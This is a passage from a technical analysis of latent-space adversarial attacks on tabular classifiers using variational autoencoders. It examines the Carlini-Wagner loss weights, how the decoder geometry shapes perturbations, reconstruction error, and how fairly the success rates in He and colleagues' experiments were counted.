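When λ is large enough and κ is zero, the loss is smallest where the true class and a wrong class have equal logits. Such a point may or may not be misclassified, depending on how the software breaks ties.

As the previous section showed, the search also crosses the boundary repeatedly. In the toy case with λ = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent first crosses on the seventh step, and after that about 70% of steps end on the side where the classifier is right. The changes never become small enough to meet the convergence test, so the search runs to step 300 and may return a failure.

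Carlini's code doesn't have this problem because it stores the shortest successful change from any step and returns that one.

Raising κ gives a safety margin. The minimum moves to m = −κ, the distance becomes (m₀ + κ)/G, and the threshold for λ becomes 2(m₀ + κ)/G². In the toy case with κ = 0.5, the target is δ = 1.75, so the code has to move about 17% further than it would without the margin, and λ must be at least 1.75. At λ = 2, about four steps in five would now end in a misclassification.

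The safety margin also protects against changes to the input after the search. Wiyatno and colleagues note that with κ = 0, a slight further change may restore the right label. Carlini and Wagner make such a change when they round their images at the end, because pixel values in an image file are whole numbers from 0 to 255. When the rounding undoes an attack, they repair it by changing one pixel at a time, which worked every time. Attacks on tabular data involve a coarser kind of rounding, when the arg max turns probabilities into a category.

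He and colleagues kept κ at 0 and suggest that future work adjust it during the attack. Carlini and Wagner also used κ = 0 for their main results, but raised it to make examples that would fool a second network as well as the one they attacked.

### A separate weight for each input

A very large λ can make the minimum harder to reach, even if every λ above the threshold gives the same minimum. Carlini and Wagner found that when c is large, the first steps go wherever the margin loss falls fastest, regardless of the distance, and the search can end at a needlessly long perturbation.

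The toy case shows the overshooting, although it has only one direction to move in. With λ = 10, the first step takes δ from 0 to 2.0, past the boundary at 1.5. The penalty then shrinks δ until it drops below 1.5, and the next step takes it to 3.0. A search that returns its last step is now more likely to succeed, because about four steps in five end past the boundary, but the change may be twice as long as it needs to be.

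Carlini and Wagner tested c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew longer. They concluded that the best choice is usually the smallest c that makes the attack succeed. In 70% of cases, this choice gave a perturbation within 5% of the shortest that any c produced, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

To find that value, Carlini's code starts with c = 0.001 for each image and runs the whole attack. If the attack fails, the code multiplies c by ten and tries again. After the first success, it tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked, and it keeps halving the gap in this way. By default, it does nine rounds. On the toy case, they would go like this:

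| Round | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | fails |
| 5 | 10 | succeeds |
| 6 | 5.5 | succeeds |
| 7 | 3.25 | succeeds |
| 8 | 2.125 | succeeds |
| 9 | 1.5625 | succeeds |

The ninth weight is just above the threshold of 1.5, which the code never had to calculate.

Each round of the search takes up to 10,000 steps of Adam, so one image can need 90,000. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds when they compared loss functions. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for another attack library, describes the attack as much slower than most and suggests fixing c to speed it up.

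He and colleagues took that shortcut, though they needed it less. Nine rounds of their 300 steps would take only 2,700 steps per record, and their networks are much smaller than those used for photographs. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so most inputs need fewer than 10,000 steps per round.

Results on Adult suggest that the attack missed some successes because its weight was fixed. It fooled the MLP on 51.0% of the test records. With the same VAE and classifier, DeltaZ, the method that multiplies the code, reached 73.4%, and PGD in the latent space reached 59.2%. So the decoder could produce misclassified versions of many more records than the attack found. A low λ is a likely reason, although the faulty stopping rule could also have lost some successes. On other datasets, λ = 1 was clearly enough. For example,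 the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time against TabTransformer on Covertype. We would expect this difference if the threshold varies between datasets while λ stays fixed.

Another option is to adjust the weight within a single run. In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on tables that maximises the classifier's loss, subject to a limit on how improbable the altered record may become under a learned model of how the columns depend on each other. The attack ignores the limit for the first steps, then applies a weight to the amount by which the record exceeds it. The weight starts at zero, rises after every step that leaves the record over the limit and falls once the record is back within it.

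Zhou and colleagues used He and colleagues' VAE attack as a baseline. On a dataset of website addresses, with both attacks held to the same limits, their own attack cut a TabTransformer's accuracy from 93.6% to 2.1%, and the VAE attack cut it to 28.4%. The two attacks differ in so many ways that this comparison is weak evidence about the value of an adaptive weight. But latent attacks could easily use the same rule by raising λ for as long as the classifier still labels the record correctly.

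### The sweep on Adult

He and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 1 in one experiment, attacking the MLP on Adult. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the attack's success rate from 52% to 67% and the average length of the latent perturbation from 0.45 to 0.85. The success rate was still rising at λ = 1, the largest value they tried.

They describe this as a trade-off between success and imperceptibility, and recommend a λ between 0.7 and 0.9, although their main experiments used 1. But for a single record in the linear case, raising λ lengthens the perturbation without producing a success until λ reaches the threshold, and raising it further should change only the amount of overshooting. The trade-off appears when all records share one λ, because a value high enough for the hard records causes unnecessary overshooting on the easy ones. Searching for λ separately for each record would avoid most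 of this.

The average lengths fit that account loosely. A run that stops short of the boundary makes a change of length λG/2, so halving λ halves the length, and the observed averages did nearly halve. If the averages include failed runs, many of the runs may have stopped short. But the drop could have other causes, because overshooting also grows with λ, and if the averages cover only successful runs, the λ = 1 average includes harder records that need longer changes.

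A bigger problem is that the main results give a success rate of 51.0% for the same dataset, classifier and λ for which the sweep gives 67%. This gap of 16 percentage points is as large as the effect of doubling λ within the sweep. The number of steps may partly explain it, since the description of the sweep gives limits of both 300 and 500 steps, while the main experiments used 300. The learning rate may also have differed. The sweep is reasonable evidence that a higher λ raises the success rate, but not of what that rate is at any particular λ.

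He and colleagues also tried seven learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3. Higher rates produced more successes and larger perturbations, with little further gain above 0.2. They explain that at 0.01 the search runs out of steps before reaching the boundary.

This would be surprising in the linear case with the squared penalty. Plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.01 closes 2% of the remaining distance to the minimum at each step, so less than 1% is left after 300 steps. The explanation works better with the unsquared penalty, where the code moves a fixed distance per step. With λ = 1 and G = 1.2, that distance is 0.002, so 300 steps cover only 0.6. The experiments may therefore have used the unsquared penalty, but a decoder that is far from linear could also slow the search.

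### What a distance in the code measures

The L2 penalty limits how far the code moves. How far the record moves depends on the decoder. For a small δ, the decoded record changes by about Jδ, where J is the decoder Jacobian, and the length of that change is

√( δᵀJᵀJδ )

In the toy case, JᵀJ is 1² + 2² = 5, so the record moves √5, or about 2.2, times as far as the code. With more than one latent coordinate, the factor depends on the direction of the step. Suppose the decoder turns a code (z₁, z₂) into a record (3z₁, 0.5z₂). A step of 0.4 in the first coordinate moves the record by 1.2, and the same step in the second moves it by 0.2. The penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 for both steps.

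This affects which perturbation the attack finds. Suppose the margin falls by 1 for every unit that either feature rises, and the attack has to lower it by 1. The shortest change to the code and the shortest change to the record are then quite different:

| | Change to the code | Its length | Change to the record | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest in the code | (0.32, 0.05) | 0.33 | (0.97, 0.03) | 0.97 |
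| Shortest in the record | (0.17, 1.00) | 1.01 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 |

The latent attack would choose the change in the first row. This change moves the code a third as far as the alternative does, but it moves the record 38% further because nearly all of it is in the coordinate that the decoder stretches most.

That can be a sensible choice. If the codes follow the standard Gaussian prior, the first feature in this example has a standard deviation of 3 across the dataset and the second has 0.5. The latent attack shifts the first feature by about a third of its standard deviation, while the other solution shifts the second by a whole standard deviation, which is more unusual for real data. Distance in the code therefore measures a change relative to how much the data normally vary.

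However, this argument depends on the codes following the prior, and He and colleagues used values of β so small that training enforced the prior only weakly. They also say the latent penalty keeps each altered record close to the original, but it does so only indirectly. Converting the sweep's figure of 0.85 into a distance between records requires J, which changes from one record to the next. Latent lengths from two separately trained VAEs can't be compared directly either.

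Geometers call JᵀJ a pullback metric. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, use a version of it to study attacks on the VAE itself, where a small change to the input is meant to ruin the reconstruction. They show that the best attack exploits the directions that the networks stretch most. They also compute robustness scores from how much the networks stretch each direction, and find that the scores correlate with β. This gives some reason to suspect that a VAE with a very small β stretches directions unevenly, although they did not measure the VAEs used for tables.

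### Penalties on the decoded input

If closeness to the original input matters, the attack can penalize the decoded change directly. Panagiotou and colleagues did this when searching for counterfactual explanations, using one penalty for changes to the record and another for changes to its latent code. For images, *Latent Transfer Attack* penalizes the decoded picture when any pixel changes by more than a set budget, on the grounds that a limit on the code has "no principled correspondence" to a limit on pixels.

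*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ties the result to the original input in another way. It decodes the original code and the altered code, takes the difference between the two outputs and adds it to the original image:

altered image = x + dec(z + δ) − dec(z)

When δ is zero, this returns the original exactly, so reconstruction error no longer counts as part of the change. However, the result is no longer a decoder output, so it may lie off the learned manifold. In tabular data, adding such a difference to a categorical value could also produce an invalid category.

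Two of the attempts by He and colleagues to change fewer columns, described in the previous section, also put a penalty on the decoded record. The first, the smooth approximation of the number of changed columns, has a weakness in its formula. For a column that has changed by an amount d, it adds

σ( 20·|d| − 0.1 )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. An unchanged column already adds 0.48. A column that has changed by 0.3, or about a third of a standard deviation, adds 0.997, and at that point the curve is almost flat. The penalty therefore has almost no gradient for the columns that have changed most, and the optimiser gets no signal to restore them. The attack success rate actually rose slightly as they raised the weight on this penalty, from 51% to a high of 55.4%, which also suggests that it was doing little to restrain the attack.

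The second penalty, the sum of absolute changes, lowered the success rate steadily:

| Penalty weight | Attack success rate | Average total change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 4.45 |
| 0.1 | 45.8% | 4.27 |
| 0.25 | 40.0% | 3.86 |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 3.53 |
| 1 | 29.0% | 2.55 |

He and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between the success of the attack and the size of the change. But the trade-off would look different if they had raised λ when they added the new penalty. In the toy case, the record changes by δ + 2δ = 3δ, so a penalty with weight α adds 3αδ to the loss. This raises the threshold for λ from 1.5 to 1.5 + 1.5α, which is 3 at α = 1. With λ = 2, the attack would reach the boundary without the extra penalty but stop at δ = 0.5 with it. The distance to the boundary is the same in both cases.

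The attack may have lost some of its successes on Adult for the same reason. The experiment measures the effect of increasing the penalties without increasing the reward for crossing the boundary. Finding the smallest total change that still fools the classifier would have required searching for a new λ at each penalty weight.

For images, Carlini and Wagner reduce the number of changed pixels without any such penalty. They run the L2 attack, find pixels whose changes contribute little, and freeze those at their original values. They repeat this on the remaining pixels until the attack fails, then keep the last successful result. A latent attack cannot freeze a column by fixing one latent coordinate, because several coordinates may affect the same column. It could restore the column's original value after decoding, before passing the record to the classifier. But the decoder generated the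 other columns' values along with the one being replaced, so they may not fit the original value.

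## Why should a decoded perturbation be more realistic than a direct one?

A direct attack changes the features that the classifier is most sensitive to and leaves the rest unchanged. A good decoder has learned which features change together, so it should turn any small change in the code into a coordinated change in the record. But the decoder has learned this only for codes like those used in training, and the L2 penalty is the only term in the attack's objective that keeps the search among them.

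### How the decoder filters the gradient

Let g be the gradient of the logit margin with respect to the input's features, as before. A direct gradient step with learning rate η changes the input by

−η · g

A latent attack with λ = 1 begins by moving the code by −η · Jᵀg. For small movements, the decoded input changes by J times the change in the code, which gives

−η · JJᵀg

To a first approximation, the two steps differ only by the matrix JJᵀ. The singular values of J are the factors by which the decoder stretches different latent directions. JJᵀ multiplies the part of g along each decoded direction by the square of that direction's singular value, and it removes any part of g that the decoder cannot produce.

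Suppose a decoder turns the code (z₁, z₂) into (3z₁, 0.5z₂, 0), where the third feature is a corner pixel that is black in every training image. If the margin is equally sensitive to all three features, a direct step changes them all by the same amount. A latent step leaves the corner pixel black and changes the first feature 36 times as much as the second, because 3² is 36 times 0.5².

In the ideal case, where the codes follow the standard Gaussian prior and the decoder is roughly linear, the weighting JJᵀ is the covariance matrix of the decoded data, which measures how much each feature varies and how much each pair varies together. If the classifier responds to only one feature, the latent step then changes the other features by as much as a linear regression on that feature would predict.

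### Realism against distance

In the toy case, where x₂ is always twice x₁, both attacks have to raise x₁ by 1.5 to reach the boundary.

| | Direct attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Change to (x₁, x₂) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 3) |
| Length of the change | 1.5 | 3.35 |
| Distance from the data's line afterwards | 1.34 | 0 |

The latent attack makes a change more than twice as long as the direct attack's. However, the latent attack's result still follows the rule that all the data follow, while the direct attack's result does not.

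Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. The shortest successful change on the manifold can never be shorter than the shortest successful change overall, because a direct attack can also make changes on the manifold. For a flat manifold and a linear margin, the ratio of their lengths depends on what fraction of g's squared length lies along the manifold. In the toy case, this fraction is a fifth, so the ratio is √5. For a photograph with 20 directions along the manifold out of 3,072, a gradient pointing in a random direction would make the on-manifold change about 12 times as long as the direct one.

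In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) used gradient steps to make a classifier label photographs of faces as blond, changing either the pixels or a latent code. Changing the pixels produced noise, while changing the code altered the hair. The first result was closer to the original in pixel space and the second was closer in latent space, so ranking the attacks by distance gives opposite orders in the two spaces.

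### What the theorems prove

Dombrowski and colleagues also formalize the JJᵀ argument. They assume that the data fill a thin layer around a surface with fewer dimensions than the input. Their main theorem is about normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose code has as many numbers as the input. If a flow fits the data well, the factors by which JJᵀ multiplies the directions leading out of the layer shrink to zero as the layer gets thinner. This happens because the flow must squash those directions to fit nearly all of the Gaussian prior's probability into the layer.

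They tested this on a helix in three-dimensional space. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for direct steps and 0.01 for steps in the flow's code. On photographs and X-rays, the flows' Jacobians had a few large singular values and many small ones, as the theory predicts.

The theorem for VAEs is weaker and assumes that the decoder can produce every point of the data manifold. Its proof follows a path in latent space whose decoded output crosses the layer. The proof treats the path's latent length as constant while the layer thins, so each unit of latent distance must move the output less and less. This conclusion would not follow for a decoder that crossed a thinner layer in a proportionally shorter latent step.

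Dombrowski and colleagues add that a perfectly trained autoencoder outputs only points on the data manifold if its code has the same dimension as the manifold. But perfect reconstruction ensures only that the decoder can produce every real input. The decoder could still produce points off the manifold from codes that the encoder assigns to no real input.

A later theorem has the same gap. In *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient descent in the code is equivalent to gradient descent along the data manifold, with distances measured by the code, up to an error proportional to the square of the learning rate. However, the theorem applies to invertible models, such as flows and diffusion models, and assumes that the model maps every code onto the data manifold. It describes how the search moves over the model's outputs but doesn't establish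 whether those outputs are realistic.

A search in latent space can still pass through regions with no data. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) generated data on a wavy surface, removed the points in the middle, and trained a VAE and a normalizing flow on the rest. Plain gradient searches in either model's latent space went straight through the hole. A flow can squeeze the hole into a small part of its latent space but cannot remove it, because it maps a connected space continuously. The theorem for flows allows this because it only requires nearly all of the probability to land on the data.

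### What the training bound ensures

He and colleagues claim that VAEs provide "theoretical guarantees that generated samples remain within the data distribution". The theory behind VAE training is a bound on the probability that the model assigns to a real record x:

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) − KL( encoder's distribution ‖ prior )

The average is over codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution for x, and p(x) is the probability density of generating x by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it. Raising the right-hand side raises the minimum possible value of p(x), so the bound supports the claim that a well-trained VAE can generate the real records.

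Training a model to maximize log p(x) does much less to rule out unrealistic records than to cover real ones. Compare a perfect model with one that generates nonsense half the time and is otherwise perfect. The second model assigns half as much probability to each real record, which lowers log p(x) by only ln 2, or about 0.69. Even generating nonsense 99% of the time lowers it by only about 4.6.

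The bound also applies to codes drawn at random, whereas an attacker chooses them. Random sampling may reach a bad region once in 10,000 draws, which hardly matters for generating data, but a gradient search can move directly toward it. Moving there can help the attack succeed if the classifier is less reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

He and colleagues add a classification loss and multiply the KL term by a β of at most 0.01, so they don't train on this bound.

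The toy case shows what such a small β does. Suppose the encoder gives each record a cloud of codes with standard deviation σ. The decoded copies then have an average squared error of 5σ², and the KL term penalizes narrow clouds. Minimising the sum gives

σ² = β / (10 + β)

The best σ, the standard deviation of a record's cloud, is 0.30 with β = 1 and 0.01 with β = 0.001. The attack moves the code by 1.5, which is 5 standard deviations in the first case and 150 in the second. With the smaller β, the decoder has been trained on the codes along the way only if other records' clouds cover them.

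*CoVAE* (2025) describes the same effect of a low β, which makes the encoding almost deterministic. It also describes the "prior hole" problem, in which the codes of the real data don't fill the prior, leaving regions that do not decode to anything like the data. A hole may still produce realistic output, because the decoder is smooth and may interpolate sensibly between the codes it was trained on, but this has to be measured.

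### Measurements away from the training codes

VAE decoders produce their worst images from codes drawn directly from the prior. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) reports that such codes do not decode to valid images in the VAEs used by the image generators FLUX and Stable Diffusion. These generators rely on a separate diffusion model to supply codes that the decoder can handle. An attack starts from a real image's code and usually moves only a short distance, so these results overstate the risk that it will produce an unrealistic image.

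*Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports a closer test, which added Gaussian noise of up to half the codes' standard deviation to the codes of real molecules, decoded the results, and used chemistry software to check whether each was a valid, connected molecule. The share of valid molecules across the noise levels was 32.6% for one VAE, 44.4% for another and 90.5% for TopVAE, designed to avoid such failures. The invalid molecules were concentrated in sparse regions at the edge of the code space.

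In the attack on Adult, the latent perturbation had an average length of 0.85 at λ = 1, or about 0.21 per coordinate when spread over 16 coordinates. If the codes have a standard deviation near 1, this is about the middle of the range of noise levels tested on molecules. But small errors usually matter less in a table than in a molecule, which one misplaced atom can make invalid. The large difference between the three VAEs is the more useful finding, because it shows that realism near a real code depends heavily on how the VAE was trained.

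Random noise may also miss the worst directions. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, used PGD to find the small latent change that alters the decoded image most. On digits, clothing and faces, raising the limit on that change moved the images further from the original reconstructions. But they scored quality by similarity to the original reconstruction, so turning a clean 3 into a clean 8 would also lower the score. This is good evidence that small latent changes can have large effects, but weaker evidence that the resulting images are unrealistic.

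The most direct evidence for tabular data comes from Pegios and colleagues. They trained a VAE with a five-dimensional code and a β of 0.0001 on a 13-column version of Adult, with every column scaled to between 0 and 1. They then searched for changes to the code that would make a classifier predict a high income, and measured each result's distance from the nearest training record. The table compares plain gradient descent, the same search with a penalty on the decoded change, and a search that avoids regions where the decoder is uncertain.

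| Gradient steps | Plain search | With a penalty on the decoded change | Avoiding uncertain regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 150 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The plain search moved steadily away from the data, even though the decoder produced every result. Its success rate was 99% throughout, so the later steps gained almost nothing. The cautious search succeeded for only 70% of records after 50 steps, but 96% after 100. At similar success rates, its results were about a third as far from real records as the plain search's.

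The Carlini and Wagner objective should drift less than this plain search, because it penalizes distance and stops rewarding confidence once the attack succeeds. The middle column suggests that a distance penalty prevents most of the drift, although Pegios and colleagues applied theirs to the decoded record.

The drift also varies with the data. On a credit table with ten numerical columns, the distances after 150 steps were 0.026 for the plain search and 0.024 for the one that avoids uncertain regions. Adult has seven yes-or-no columns, which probably account for part of the difference. Flipping one can create a combination that few training records share, which puts the record a full unit away from all the others.

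### When the code is as large as the record

JJᵀ can remove a direction entirely only if the decoder cannot produce it. A code with k numbers can produce changes in at most k independent directions, so a table with many more than k columns must lose some. The code lengths that He and colleagues chose give the following minimum numbers of lost directions for the numerical columns.

| Dataset | Numerical columns | Code length | Numerical directions that must vanish |
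|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 57 | 16 | 41 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| German | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Electricity | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Covertype | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Adult | 4 | 16 | 0 |

For four of the six datasets, the length of the code does not rule out any combination of small numerical changes. Electricity, for example, has eight columns in total and a code of eight numbers. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) gives the usual condition for a decoder's outputs to form a smooth surface, which is that J has full rank, meaning that no latent direction is redundant. But if J has full rank and the code is as large as the record, this surface can be a solid region of the input space, and saying that a record lies on it tells us very little.

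In the extreme case, the decoder just copies its code. Suppose the toy case has a two-number code and dec(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂). Reconstruction is perfect, and every real record is encoded on the line z₂ = 2z₁. But JJᵀ is now the identity matrix, so the latent attack makes the same change as the direct one, (1.5, 0), and moves the record off the line.

A larger code can still work if J stretches the unrealistic directions very little. The KL term encourages this by raising the training loss when information is spread over more of the code than necessary. Suppose x₁ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At β = 1, the training loss of the copying decoder is about 1.9 higher than that of the original decoder, which uses one number and ignores the other. At β = 0.001, the difference is about 0.005, so training only weakly favors the original decoder, which would keep the attack on the line.

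A longer code also leaves more empty space between records. If each record's cloud covers a hundredth of the range of every coordinate, a hundred clouds can fill a one-number code. With 16 numbers, each cloud covers only 10⁻³² of the space, so the clouds of Adult's roughly 21,000 training records cover almost none of it. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a longer code or a looser prior can improve reconstruction but random codes then decode to worse outputs.

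He and colleagues tuned the code length and β for the best reconstruction, which favours settings that make the decoder constrain the attack less. The JJᵀ argument is therefore strongest for Phishing, which has the most columns per code dimension, and weakest for Electricity, which has a full-sized code and the smallest β they used.

### Keeping the search among the training codes

The L2 penalty keeps the code near its starting point, but it depends only on distance, so a step into a gap is penalised as much as an equally long step towards other records. The classifier's output does not reliably reveal the gap either. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) maps the two-dimensional latent space of a VAE trained on handwritten digits and finds separate regions, narrow transitions and small islands. It cautions that a classifier's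 confidence does not measure whether a decoded output is physically valid.

The search that Pegios and colleagues used to avoid uncertain regions needs a decoder that also estimates its own uncertainty, which they design to grow away from the training codes. It replaces the latent gradient Jᵀg with M⁻¹Jᵀg, where

M = JᵀJ + KᵀK

and K holds the derivatives of the uncertainty with respect to the code. The KᵀK part shrinks steps that would change the uncertainty quickly, such as those leading into a gap. The JᵀJ part cancels the decoder's uneven stretching, so without KᵀK every direction that the decoder can produce would count equally. This gives up the automatic shrinking of weak directions that the original argument relied on, and depends on the uncertainty estimate instead. Pegios and colleagues say that existing ways of making that estimate work only for short codes.

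Researchers who search VAE codes for useful molecules have the same problem. *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (2025) argues that it is hard to define a region of latent space that reliably excludes invalid molecules. *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES* (2024) proposes a score, computed from the decoder alone, that tends to be higher for codes that decode to valid outputs. An attacker could add this score to the Carlini and Wagner objective as a third term, though its usefulness depends on how well the decoder fits the data.

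Another option is to restrict the direction of each step. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Examples* argues that confining an attack to a simple Gaussian code is not enough to preserve an input's meaning. Its method computes the independent directions spanned by a batch of real codes and perturbs only along those. This would work in the copying example, where the real codes span a single line, but it would barely restrict the attack if the neighbouring codes spread in every direction.

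A VAE can also be trained to leave fewer gaps in its latent space. Khan and Storkey used mixup, which trains a network on blends of pairs of examples, to fill these gaps. They report that this improved both robustness and reconstruction, unlike raising β. Blending is difficult for tabular data because no record has an occupation halfway between two others.

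## How much does the autoencoder change an input before any attack is made?

An attacked record differs from the original for two reasons. The autoencoder does not copy the record exactly, and the attack then moves the code. The total change is the sum of the two effects:

dec(z + δ) − x = ( dec(z) − x ) + ( dec(z + δ) − dec(z) )

The first bracket is the reconstruction error, and the second is the change made by the attack. The L2 penalty limits only the second. Each record's reconstruction error is fixed once the VAE is trained, so no choice of λ or κ can reduce it.

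The toy decoder, dec(z) = (z, 2z), shows how this affects an attack. Suppose a record is at (1, 2.5), slightly off the line of points the decoder can produce. An encoder that picks the nearest point on the line gives z = 1.2, which decodes to (1.2, 2.4). The margin falls by 2 for every unit that x₁ rises, so it has dropped by 0.4 before the attack begins. If the record's margin was 0.3, its decoded copy is already in a different class. A record at (1, 1.5) decodes to (0.8, 1.6), which raises the margin by 0.4, so the attack has to lower it by that much more. The m₀ in the threshold for λ is therefore the margin of the decoded copy.

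### How closely the VAEs copy their tables

He et al. measured the reconstruction of numerical columns with mean squared error and R², the share of a column's variance that the copy reproduces. The columns have a standard deviation of 1, so the square root of the mean squared error is a typical error in standard deviations. The last column of this table is the share of wrong categories times the number of categorical columns.

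| Dataset | R² | Typical numerical error | Categories recovered | Wrong categories per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 0.97 | 0.17 | 99.99% | under 0.01 |
| Adult | 0.97 | 0.18 | 98.6% | 0.1 |
| Electricity | 0.94 | 0.26 | 99.9% | under 0.01 |
| Pendigits | 0.94 | 0.24 | none in the data | none in the data |
| Phishing | 0.83 | 0.39 | 95.5% | 1.3 |
| German | 0.79 | 0.47 | 73.9% | 2.9 |

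A decoded German record has, on average, almost three of its 11 categories wrong before any attack.

On Adult, reconstruction probably accounts for most of the changed columns, as explained earlier, but the attack probably accounts for most of the size of the change. The average total change was 4.45, and reconstruction error in the numerical columns contributes at most about 0.7 of that.

He et al. also trained each VAE without the classification head. With the head, the mean squared error was between 8% and 40% lower, depending on the dataset. Categories were recovered about equally well, though very slightly worse on Adult and Electricity. The improvement in reconstruction is a little surprising, because the head and the decoder share the code's limited capacity. The results give one figure per case and no spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.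 The ablation also measures only the VAE, so it doesn't show how the head affects the attack. A code that keeps the classes apart might make the boundary easier for the attack to find, or it might put the boundary further away.

They also compared the VAE with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce records that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

| Dataset | R², VAE | R², GAN | Categories recovered, VAE | Categories recovered, GAN |
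|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | 0.87 | 98.6% | 11.6% |
| Phishing | 0.83 | 0.45 | 95.5% | 86.2% |
| Pendigits | 0.94 | 0.69 | none in the data | none in the data |

A VAE has an advantage here because it is trained to reproduce its inputs, and a standard GAN is not. But the GAN's score of 11.6% on Adult looks like the result of a fault in the setup. About nine in ten people in that dataset were born in the United States, so a model that always guessed "United States" for country of birth and got the other seven columns wrong would score about 11%. The comparison supports using a VAE for reconstruction, but the size of the gap on Adult is weak evidence about GANs in general.

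### The failure on German credit

German is also where the latent attacks failed. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Classifier | Latent Carlini and Wagner | Latent PGD | DeltaZ | Direct FGSM | Direct PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 9.4 | 18.1 | 8.1 | 98.7 | 89.5 |
| Soft decision tree | 11.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 | 100.0 | 95.4 |
| TabTransformer | 13.4 | 18.1 | 10.7 | 90.5 | 87.8 |

He and colleagues blame poor reconstruction, which they attribute to the small dataset. A plausible mechanism is that when a code carries little information about a column, a decoder trained on squared error outputs something close to the column's average, and its arg max tends towards the most common category. The attack can then change the output only slightly by moving the code.

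A fixed λ that was too low for German cannot be the whole explanation. Latent PGD has no λ or distance penalty, and it still succeeded on fewer than one record in five. But it had a limit of 0.5 on each latent coordinate, so a run with a larger limit would show whether the decoder can produce misclassified records further away.

Reconstruction quality does not predict attack success well across datasets. Phishing has the second-worst reconstruction, yet the attack succeeded on 74% to 98% of its records, compared with 29% to 51% on Adult, where reconstruction is excellent. The evidence that reconstruction quality causes attacks to succeed or fail comes mostly from one small dataset.

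The German VAE may also have had too little training. He and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through about 700 records in batches of 512, which gives two updates per pass, or about 200 in total, whereas the Adult VAE had more than 8,000. They chose the number of passes by a search on validation data, so more training may not have helped. They do not separate the effect of few updates from the effect of few records, which could be done by training the Adult VAE on 700 records with as many updates as before.

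### Counting successes fairly

If the classifier already mislabels dec(z) and κ = 0, both terms of the attack's loss are zero at δ = 0, so the search stops immediately and returns the reconstruction. This counts as a success with a latent perturbation of length zero, which also lowers the average perturbation length. This may be good enough for an attacker, but it shows only that the classifier is sensitive to the VAE's errors, which in the German dataset might include a different loan purpose or job.

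A fair success rate therefore needs a baseline, the share b of records that the classifier labels correctly in the original but mislabels after encoding and decoding. If the reported success rate is s, the search itself succeeded on

(s − b) / (1 − b)

of the records that still needed an attack. With s at 51% and b at 10%, this is 46%. With s at 10% and b at 9%, it is about 1%.

He and colleagues do not report b. Their success formula counts every attacked record whose final label is wrong, which would include records the classifier got wrong before the attack. They seem to have removed such records from the German dataset, because a fifth of its 1,000 records is 200 and they attacked only about 152. A classifier with 76% accuracy would get roughly that many right, though they attribute the number to the size of the dataset.

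Their results put some limits on b. The search does not change any record that reconstruction has already pushed over the boundary, so b cannot be higher than the success rate. For the MLP on German, b is therefore at most 9.4%, and the search could account for anywhere from none to all of the successes. For TabTransformer on Adult, DeltaZ used the same VAE and succeeded on only 3.8% of records. Unless DeltaZ moved some records back across the boundary, b is at most 3.8%, and the search produced most of the Carlini and Wagner attack's 29.0% success rate. For the MLP on Adult, every latent attack succeeded on at least half the records, so the results give no useful limit.

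The paper reports an "accuracy delta", the change in accuracy when a classifier is trained on reconstructed records instead of real ones. This is a poor substitute for b because a retrained classifier can adapt to the VAE's errors, while the attacked classifier was not trained on them. On Phishing, the GAN had an accuracy delta of only 0.0004 even though it reproduced less than half the variance of the numerical columns.

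Tests on images confirm that a copy can look good and still make a classifier perform worse. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) describes passing chest X-rays through Stable Diffusion's VAE. In a visual check, 100 copies received an average quality score of 4.5 out of 5. But a classifier's AUC for lung lesions (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from 0.766 to 0.728, and its AUC for other findings also fell.

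Reconstruction error affects the measured distance as well as the success rate. The length of δ leaves this error out, so a fair comparison with a direct attack has to measure the change from x. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports both a no-attack success rate, which averaged 10.2%, and image quality relative to the original. He et al. measure the number of changed columns and the total change from the original record, but only for the Adult dataset. In their sweep of λ, they report only the length of the latent perturbation.

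### A more accurate autoencoder

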